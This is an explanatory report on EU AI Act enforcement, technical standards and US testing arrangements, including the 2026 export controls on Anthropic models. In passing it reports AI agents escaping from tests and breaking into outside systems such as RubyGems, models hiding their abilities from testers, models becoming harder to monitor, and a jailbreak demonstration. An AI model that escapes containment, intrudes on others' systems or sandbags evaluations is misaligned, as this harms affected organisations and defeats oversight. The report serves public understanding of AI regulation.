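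Market restrictions may also come too late to prevent a repeat. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out that developers can say they have fixed a problem, or have shut down one model and moved to another. In an interview for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), he suggested that regulators specify which safeguards they could demand, such as restricting a model's internet access until the developer solves the problem.

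The AI Office may open another structured dialogue before it requests a measure. A developer of a model with systemic risk can use this dialogue to offer commitments, such as adding a safeguard against requests for help with hacking. The Commission can then make the commitments binding and declare that it sees no further grounds for action. Christoph compared this to competition law, where a company can settle an investigation by offering remedies, without a formal finding that it broke the rules.

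Commitments can produce a fix sooner than a contested order would, but Article 93 sets no time limit for the dialogue. Christoph warned that if the first dialogues ended in vague assurances, developers would conclude that the office was reluctant to confront them. Enforcing a commitment may also take time, because Article 101 doesn't list breaking one as a separate ground for a fine. The procedural rules do allow the Commission to reopen a case if a developer breaks its commitments or if the commitments don't work.

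### The right to a hearing, and when the Commission can act first

Article 94 gives model developers the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. The Commission must explain its reasons for an order and tell the developer how to challenge it. It must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond before acting, but in an emergency it can act first and hear the developer afterwards.

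The 2026 procedural rules add a power for the Commission to order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market. It can do this before opening formal proceedings if a first look at the evidence suggests that the developer broke the law and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects.

Interim measures may be the Commission's fastest tool against a dangerous model, but their legal basis is open to question. The Commission adopted the rules for them under Articles 92 and 101, which authorise it to set out the details of evaluations and of proceedings that could lead to a fine. Neither article mentions interim measures, so a developer could argue that the Commission had given itself a power that only Parliament and the Council could grant.

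### How large a fine can be

According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose it on a developer that intentionally or negligently:

- broke the relevant rules of the Act
- failed to comply with a request for information, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
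- failed to carry out a measure requested under Article 93
- refused access to a model for an evaluation.

The maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger. The 3% figure is larger when turnover exceeds €500 million.

| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
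| €300 billion | €9 billion | €9 billion |

The maximum fine is therefore much larger relative to turnover for the smaller developer, at 15 per cent. The Commission can set a lower fine, and it must take account of how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and whether the fine is proportionate. It must also consider any commitments the developer made under Article 93 or in a code of practice.

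Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for all four grounds, so a developer with €300 billion in turnover could in theory be fined €9 billion for withholding documents. Christoph wrote that a developer that ignores an information request or refuses access faces at most 1 per cent of turnover or €7.5 million, but the Act uses those figures for companies that give authorities false information about AI systems.

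Before imposing a fine, the Commission opens formal proceedings and sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It can see the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and experts can usually see the rest of the file under confidentiality terms.

The Commission has five years from the conduct, or from the end of a continuing breach, to impose the fine. Steps such as a request for information restart the five-year period, normally up to a maximum of ten years in total. A developer can then go to the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Large companies have often fought the Commission's competition fines in court for years, and an AI developer facing a fine in the billions would have a strong incentive to do the same.

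The Act is less clear about whether penalties can keep growing while a developer refuses to cooperate. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments", which in other EU laws build up each day a company fails to comply, but it sets no rate for them and doesn't list them among the Commission's powers.

### Models that are still in testing

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, models set up to carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such events.

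Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. *Deep dive into the AI Act* (2024) quotes a recital stating that the definition of a general-purpose model should not cover models used solely for research, development and prototyping before their release. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around ideas such as placing something on the market. He sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to an unreleased model.

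The Commission reads the law more broadly. It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks lasts for a model's "entire lifecycle", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. Article 55 gives this reading some support because it covers risks from a model's development. The duty to notify the Commission can also begin before a model is finished. The exclusion in Article 2 doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, although legislators had in mind planned trials outside the laboratory, not a model that got out by accident.

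The Commission's case is probably strongest when the developer already sells the model in the EU or later releases it. The developer then has to show that it assessed the model's risks properly, and an escape during testing is relevant evidence. The case is weaker for a model that is never released. An order to withdraw it from the market would make little sense, and the developer could argue that it has no duties for that model.

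*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the exemption for research. The EU courts have not yet ruled on this question.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information about three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, whose company represents model developers in the EU, dates them to 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, fits that date. In it, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week. Many news reports appeared only on 1 September, including Boursorama's *IA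 : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Reports from October concern later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

In its August requests, the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect those models against theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. These companies either had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

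Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but told Euractiv that the safety questions hadn't gone to every developer because the Commission was already in close contact with some of them. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) also notes that the Commission had not said whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients.

The AI Office titled its letters "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, the Commission can fine a company for answering a simple request falsely, but it must issue a formal decision before it can penalise a company for not replying. It seems to be following the same practice here, since Euractiv reported that it would send a second request before fining a company for not replying. Article 101 doesn't require this extra step, so the Commission appears to have chosen to start more gently than it had to.

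The Commission's tone hardened on 11 September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier, asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, said that developers should get their "house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", Cornelißen reported, citing the news agency AFP. Regnier was describing powers the Commission already had, and he announced no action against a particular model.

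On the same day, researchers published an account of a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to Soares, the Commission later acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed the incident report the Act required. The attack happened before the Commission could impose fines, though the duty to report incidents had applied since August 2025. If the Commission pursued a fine, OpenAI could argue that Article 101 doesn't apply to events in May. That argument would be weaker if OpenAI still hadn't filed the report after 2 August.

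In October, Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic information requests about the summer's incidents, after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relayed the report. By late November, the Commission was seeking more details from both companies. According to Uuk's newsletter, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

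On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. Opening proceedings would be the first formal step towards a fine, but would not mean that the Commission had found a breach. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

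That statement also suggests that the Commission had not used Article 92 to test either company's models. According to Cornelißen, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September, but it probably did not get access through Article 92. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had announced no evaluation under Article 92, no order under Article 93 and no fine under Article 101.

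## How technical standards gain legal force in the EU and stay voluntary elsewhere

If the Commission brings a case against a model developer, it will have to show what the developer should have done. Most duties in the AI Act are written in general terms, so the detail has to come from technical standards or, for general-purpose models, the code of practice.

### From a general duty to a harmonised standard

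Since 1985, EU product laws have set "essential requirements" and left the technical details to European standards, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman. The AI Act takes the same approach to high-risk AI systems. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* contrasts this approach with the GDPR and the DSA, which don't follow the product-safety model.

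Article 15 of the AI Act requires software that ranks job applicants to have an "appropriate level of accuracy", but the company selling it still has to work out how to measure accuracy, which data to measure it on, and what records to keep.

The Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. The request lists the legal duties that need standards and sets a deadline. For the AI Act, it covers ten areas, including accuracy, risk management and human oversight. A joint committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Its experts join through their national standards bodies. The committee also adds an annex that matches clauses in the standard to provisions of the Act. The national bodies then comment and vote.

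Commission officials attend the committee's meetings as observers. There were seven at the time of the reply to the Ombudsman, five of them from the AI Office. The observers explain the law and comment on drafts but don't write the standards.

Once the Commission has checked the finished standard and published a reference to it, the company can rely on the presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a shift in the burden of proof. The company could show an inspector that it had followed the accuracy standard, and the inspector would then have to prove that the software broke the law anyway. The presumption wouldn't help the company in a dispute about human oversight, because *Article 40* limits it to the duties a standard covers.

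The company may also ignore the standard and interpret the law for itself. *Standard Setting* notes that the company could rely on a legal opinion or an industry guide, but neither would give it a presumption of conformity.

Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that a general AI standard can't set one accuracy threshold for every sector, because an error rate that is tolerable in content moderation could be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. A general standard can specify how to measure and record accuracy, but a company that follows it may still have to justify the level of accuracy it achieved.

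### Common specifications

If the standards bodies fail to deliver, Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write the technical rules itself, as "common specifications". The Commission must first have requested a standard, and the standards bodies must have refused the request, missed the deadline, or produced a standard that departs from the request or does not adequately address fundamental rights. The Commission must also expect no suitable standard within a reasonable period.

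Common specifications, like harmonised standards, bring a presumption of conformity, although the Commission's FAQ describes this benefit as unique to harmonised standards. Unlike with harmonised standards, a company that departs from common specifications has to justify that its own method is at least equivalent. The Commission must repeal common specifications once it publishes a reference to a harmonised standard on the same subject.

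The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no current plan to write common specifications and might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It can't yet write common specifications for general-purpose models, because Article 41's first condition is that it has requested standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), as updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission had still not requested standards for those models.

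### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Without a harmonised standard, developers of general-purpose models can follow the code of practice instead. The AI Office organised the drafting and appointed 13 independent experts to lead it, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than 1,000 participants contributed, among them developers, academics, copyright holders and civil-society groups. The Act called for a code by 2 May 2025, but the experts delivered the final text on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties took effect.

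The code has three chapters. The transparency chapter includes a form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter covers matters such as following websites' instructions not to collect their content. Both are meant for all developers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter is much longer and applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

More than two dozen companies had signed the code by early August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. No major Chinese developer was among them. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions overreach. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

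Meta's refusal to sign the code didn't exempt it from the Act. A developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it meets its duties by other adequate means. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggested that such a developer compare its measures with the code's and explain the gaps. It also warned that non-signatories might receive more requests for information and access.

The Commission and the AI Board judged the code adequate in August 2025, so signatories can rely on it to show compliance, but it doesn't give them a presumption of conformity. The European Parliament and Council confirmed this in the AI Omnibus, describing the legal effect of such codes as "limited". They also removed the Commission's power under the original Act to approve a code through a formal legal act and so give it general validity across the EU. The Commission must still assess whether a code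 covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publish the result.

In an investigation, a signatory can point to a method that the Commission has already called adequate, and the Commission would find it awkward to argue otherwise. But the burden of proof doesn't formally shift the way it would under a harmonised standard.

### From Article 55 to a test report

Article 55 requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". No harmonised standard contains such protocols, so the code adds much of the detail.

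Under the code, a developer starts by identifying the risks it has to assess. Four are compulsory:

- help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- help with cyber-attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- harmful manipulation of people.

To test for cyber-attack risks, the developer might give the model technical questions, have it try to break into a simulated network, and ask specialists to get past its safeguards. The code requires the tests to be rigorous enough for others to reproduce, and the testers to have suitable expertise and enough time and computing power.

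Testers also have to bring out the model's full abilities, because it may perform worse in a simple test than it would with tools a skilled attacker could add, or it may hide what it can do. The code therefore requires testers to match the effort and equipment of realistic attackers, and to test the model in the way the developer expects people to use it. The European Commission cites this part of the code, among others, when explaining how the rules deal with models that act as agents.

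The developer must normally also use independent outside evaluators. It can do without them if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer looked for qualified evaluators early enough and couldn't find any.

The AI Office receives the evidence in two documents. The first is a safety and security framework, in which the developer sets out in advance when it will test, how much risk it will accept and who is responsible. The second is a model report, normally due by the time the model goes on the market. It describes the tests and their results, explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable, and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples to check whether the model's answers support the developer's conclusions.

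Under the code, each developer defines the level of risk it will accept, and there is no common pass mark. Two companies could therefore get the same test result and make different decisions about release. The Commission could still challenge a developer's choice under Article 55, but it would have to argue about what the law requires because the code sets no numerical limit for all developers.

Parts of the code also need interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is devoted to just one of the safety chapter's ten commitments. It examines how developers should divide four responsibilities among their staff: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. It also includes a detailed checklist.

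### NIST's guidance and Japan's mapping

In the US, NIST gives advice on many of the same subjects. Its AI Risk Management Framework divides an organisation's work on AI risks into four functions called "govern", "map", "measure" and "manage". The US AI Safety Institute published draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models in July 2024 and revised it in January 2025. It recommended that developers work out how people might misuse a model, test for those dangers, protect the model against theft, and release it only once they have the risks under control.

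A developer that followed this advice would do much of what the EU code requires. But NIST can't demand a model report or ask the developer to justify a different method. Its guidance can still bind a supplier if a government department or private customer makes the framework a condition of a purchase, since the supplier would then risk breaching the contract by not following it.

Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries issued in April 2024, are also voluntary. NIST and the Japanese institute mapped the guidelines onto the American framework in two documents called crosswalks. The first, in April 2024, compared terms, and the second, in September, the contents. A Japanese company can use the crosswalks to see which of NIST's recommendations it already meets, which may save it work when an American customer asks about them. The mapping gives the company no presumption of conformity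 in either country.

Legislators can attach legal consequences to NIST's guidance without giving NIST any power. Texas did so in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026. The law bans certain uses of AI, such as systems built to encourage people to harm themselves or commit crimes. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $200,000 for a violation that a company can't correct. A company can defend itself by showing that it found the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework.

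The Texas law refers to the latest version of NIST's guidance, so NIST can affect the defence by revising that guidance. The defence is narrower than the EU's presumption of conformity because the company has to find the problem itself and can't rely on the framework alone.

| Document | Who writes it | What a company gains by following it | What happens if it uses another method |
|---|---|---|---|
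| Harmonised standard | CEN and CENELEC, at the Commission's request | Presumption of conformity, once the Commission has published the reference | It has to show compliance without the presumption |
| Common specifications | Commission | Presumption of conformity | It has to justify that its method is at least equivalent |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Independent experts appointed by the AI Office | A recognised way to show compliance, without a presumption | It has to show other adequate means of compliance |
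| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | No legal benefit, unless a law or contract provides one | Nothing, unless a law or contract requires the framework |

### Late standards and postponed rules

The EU's method depends on standards being ready before companies need them. The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research. They published their first standard under the request, on quality management, in October 2026, while the others were still in development.

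The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026 to uses such as screening job applicants, and a year later to AI in products such as medical devices. The Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council gave the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old dates, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

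The Commission's November 2025 proposal would have tied the start of the rules to the availability of standards and other support, with the same two dates as the latest possible start. This would have given private standards bodies some influence over when a public law took effect. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, so further delays at CEN and CENELEC won't automatically postpone the rules.

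AI is difficult to standardise, which explains part of the delay. Bisconti and Galisai point out that a standard needs methods that independent laboratories can repeat with consistent results. AI models can give different answers to the same question, developers update them often, and many existing tests are poor guides to how a model performs in practice. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that laboratories should check whether a measured property, such as an error rate, stays within stated limits when conditions vary, rather than expect identical outputs.

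About a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and also found fault with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission had also examined an obvious shortcut, ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It rejected the standard, concluding that its concept of risk and its aims differed too much from those of the Act.

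Some critics think the extra time won't solve the main problem. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes. If so, companies will face the same excessive duties in 2027 and 2028, even if every standard arrives on time.

The duties for general-purpose models applied on schedule in August 2025, in large part because of the code. Experts wrote it in less than a year, while CEN and CENELEC took more than three years to publish their first standard under the request, though the standards cover far more kinds of products and have to support a stronger legal effect. Delays to the standards have so far held up the work of national authorities much more than the AI Office's supervision of models.

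### Private drafters and public rules

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2021 that much of the real rule-making under the AI Act would happen in standards bodies. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, later objected that CEN and CENELEC published no minutes or list of participants for work that would become part of EU law. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) reproduces this objection. In July 2025 the group complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the drafting.

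The group relied on two judgments of the Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a case about building materials, the court treated a harmonised standard as part of EU law because of its legal effects. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in giving people access to such standards. The Commission replied that this reasoning covers only standards whose references it has published, not drafts or minutes.

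The Commission's broader defence is that private experts write the standards but public authorities decide whether they have legal effect. It can refuse to publish a reference to a standard, and member states and the European Parliament can object to it afterwards. The Commission also argued that companies have the necessary technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards.

In response to the charge of corporate dominance, the Commission cited a 2025 questionnaire in which more than half of the committee's experts came from civil-society groups, public authorities or academia, or were independent. That figure is hard to check because the committee's membership list omits the experts' employers and the Commission has no official statistics of its own. The number of experts is also a poor measure of influence. The Commission acknowledged that groups representing consumers, workers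 and small firms still struggle with the length and cost of the process, despite EU funding.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before it approves them. The Ombudsman still encouraged the Commission to press standards bodies for more openness. The Commission has meanwhile proposed a new law on European standardisation, with new requirements on transparency and inclusiveness (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026).

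This dispute could matter more to the AI Office if the Commission requests a standard for general-purpose models. The companies that the office supervises have much of the expertise in testing those models, and a standard they helped to write would give them a stronger legal defence than the code does.

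## The US institute: testing by agreement, with legal powers held elsewhere

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that led the company to switch off its two most capable models worldwide. The department acted under export-control law, which a separate bureau administers. The department's testing institute, now called CAISSI, had no such power. It tests models by agreement, and the legal powers that exist in the United States belong to other federal officials and to the states.

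### An institute that Congress didn't create

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and the Commerce Department announced the institute two days later. A president can reorganise work inside the executive branch, but only Congress can give an agency new powers over private companies. The Supreme Court enforced this limit in 1952, when it stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War because neither the Constitution nor any statute allowed it.

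NIST, the institute's parent, is a non-regulatory agency and had no suitable powers to share. It gave the institute scientific colleagues and a reputation for neutrality, but no inspectors or authority to impose fines.

Biden's order did compel developers in one respect, because Congress had already passed a law that allowed it. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. Biden used it to have the Commerce Department require reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including the results of their safety tests. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the department's export control agency, proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024.

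President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025, before BIS had finished those rules. The US briefly had something like the Commission's power to demand information, but that power depended on an order that the next president could cancel alone, whereas the EU can weaken the AI Act only by passing another law.

### New names and a narrower mission

The institute survived the end of Biden's order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it a new name and mission in June 2025, and a statement on the Commerce Department's *AI Safety Institute* page called the new body "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". The institute started with a broad interest in AI safety, but its mission now emphasises "demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons.

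The mission also includes comparing American models with those of rival countries and looking for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign ones. NIST also expects the institute to represent US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. It doesn't name those governments, but the EU, with its AI Act, is an obvious candidate. The institute belongs to the same international network as the AI Office but has instructions to resist some of the rules that such an office might enforce.

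The second change of name, in autumn 2026, altered the mission very little. CAISSI's task list mostly replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence".

The institute's cooperation with the security agencies has grown throughout. In November 2024 it formed a taskforce called TRAINS, with experts from the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies took part, according to NIST.

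### How the agreements work

The institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, gaining access to their major new models before and after release. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The institute had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the new administration's priorities.

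A participating developer gives the institute a model to test, often with its safeguards weakened or removed. Testers need this because a model that refuses to help with a cyber-attack may still be capable of helping, and a user who gets past the refusals could use that capability. Experts from other agencies can join the tests, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems. The developer may change its product in response to the findings but doesn't have to.

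The agreements cover models before and after release. NIST's announcement sets no minimum period for testing, so a developer could presumably hand over a model too late for the institute to test it thoroughly. The developer could also limit the tests to questions and answers, since the announcement does not provide for access to weights or training records.

By May 2026 the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. This total, the latest NIST has given, doesn't show how many tests took place before release or how often a developer changed a model as a result.

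The announcement also does not specify who decides whether to publish a result. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, so publication is possible when everyone agrees. But NIST lists far fewer than 40 evaluation reports among its publications. Three of the 2026 reports cover the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, whose developers had released the weights, so the institute could test them without permission. The public therefore learns least about the tests that depend on a developer's cooperation.

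Companies are free to decline. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that Meta still had no agreement in late June 2026, when the White House publicly urged it to submit its models. By early August, Meta and other companies had accepted a new federal review framework at a White House meeting. Public pressure may have helped persuade Meta, and so may the export-control letter that Anthropic had received on 12 June.

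### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The framework that Meta accepted came from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order concerns models with advanced hacking abilities and gives security agencies the main role. Published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) 60 days to set up two things.

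The first was a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of what a model can do in cyberspace. The agencies also had to choose a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting other officials.

The second was a voluntary framework for developers. Under the order, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model
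- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners"
- help the government choose those partners, which receive early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, which may happen before the public release. News reports often count them back from the public release instead.

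The order doesn't mention the institute. It requires the agencies to consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST, but gives the decisions to others. This leaves the institute leading unclassified evaluations while the NSA controls the classified benchmark. The law firm Ropes & Gray called putting an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial AI a significant choice, and suggested that foreign developers might hesitate to give their models to an American spy agency.

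The classified threshold makes it harder for developers to plan. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts it with the EU's public criteria. A developer may have to ask the NSA whether its model is good enough at hacking to count as a covered frontier model, instead of checking a published figure.

The Federation of American Scientists objected instead that the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. It proposed that federally funded research centres assess the evaluation standards, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decisions. The proposal would take more time and money, but the centres already have secure buildings and staff, and they don't depend on developers for money.

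### What section 3(c) rules out

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Officials therefore can't cite the benchmark or the framework as legal authority to make developers get approval before release.

The promise in section 3(c) is narrow because it covers only how to read one section of the order, and doesn't forbid a licence requirement based on another law. Under section 5, agencies keep their existing powers, and the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer couldn't sue over a breach of section 3(c) alone. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence under export-control law.

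An earlier, broader draft of the order would have given the government more time with each model. Trump had planned to sign it on 21 May but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

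Accounts of that draft agree that it had a 90-day review period but disagree on whether companies would have had to take part. The Next Web described the review as mandatory and wrote that the draft gave the government formal authority to evaluate models. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, wrote that developers would have submitted their models voluntarily. IAPP's account fits better with the limits on presidential power, since a mandatory review would have needed a basis in an existing statute, though the drafters may have thought they had one.

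### A framework the public can't read

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the framework on time. It wouldn't disclose what was in it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Officials went over the final version with a larger group of companies on 4 August.

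The order classified the benchmark but not the framework, so observers had expected to be able to read the framework. But Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration planned to give the details only to participating companies. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

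Most of what is known comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them. The fullest account is Nolan's (2026) *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The framework reportedly covers models that are state of the art, pose a risk to national security, and are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights to itself. One person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials hadn't clearly defined either of the first two conditions.

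Companies are reportedly expected to submit models that are almost ready for launch. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments where the government logs access in detail, and even the developer's employees may face limits on using them. If these reports are right, the review could restrict a company's internal use of an unreleased model. Some of the summer's escaped agents came from such use. A mixed group of administration officials runs the review, with no single agency in charge.

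Models with published weights seem to fall outside the framework. Their developers avoid a review, but some fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that look government-approved. The exclusion also covers the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most.

The critics who spoke to Nolan or made public statements disagree about how much regulation is desirable. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable rules, objected that rules meant to protect the public don't work if only the companies know them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, saw the beginnings of a "de facto licensing regime" negotiated in private. Both need to see the text to judge whether the framework is really voluntary.

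The administration has since added more voluntary measures. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which includes independent audits and internal controls (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten practices for companies whose AI agents act outside their instructions during training or testing. One is to notify the government. A developer that did not report such an incident would be ignoring federal advice in the US, but could be breaking Article 55 in the EU.

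### The export-control letter to Anthropic

Export controls are the strongest power the federal government has used against an AI model. BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. A company that exports without a required licence risks heavy fines, and employees who do so deliberately can go to prison.

Anthropic received such a letter at 5.21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, days after releasing two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company gives its account in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter barred all foreign nationals from accessing the models, whether inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no practical way to separate foreign users from American ones at that scale, so it disabled both models for everyone.

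The letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that someone had shown the government a way to jailbreak Fable 5. It replied that the demonstration had found only a few minor software flaws that were already known, and that other companies' models could find them too.

A senior administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Amazon had raised the concerns and that the administration thought Anthropic had failed to take them seriously.

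The department relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He wrote in his letter that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, and he reserved the right to change the terms at any time. On 30 June he ended the licence requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The restrictions had lasted 18 days.

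The law firm Mayer Brown's note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented, and the step may not have been lawful. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that this applies only when someone "releases" the technology. A person who types a question into Fable receives an answer and never sees the model's weights or code. BIS had written in 2016 that having potential access to a technology was not a release, and it had treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

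The government's best reply is probably that a rival can use distillation, which means training its own model on another model's answers. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, giving someone access starts to look like transferring technology. The same essay finds this argument weak, because people can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the export rules don't treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the US as an export.

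The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in specified countries, including Russia and China, although the letter covered foreign nationals from all countries. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. The restrictions ended a week later, which may have left the courts with little to decide.

### What the letter changed for voluntary testing

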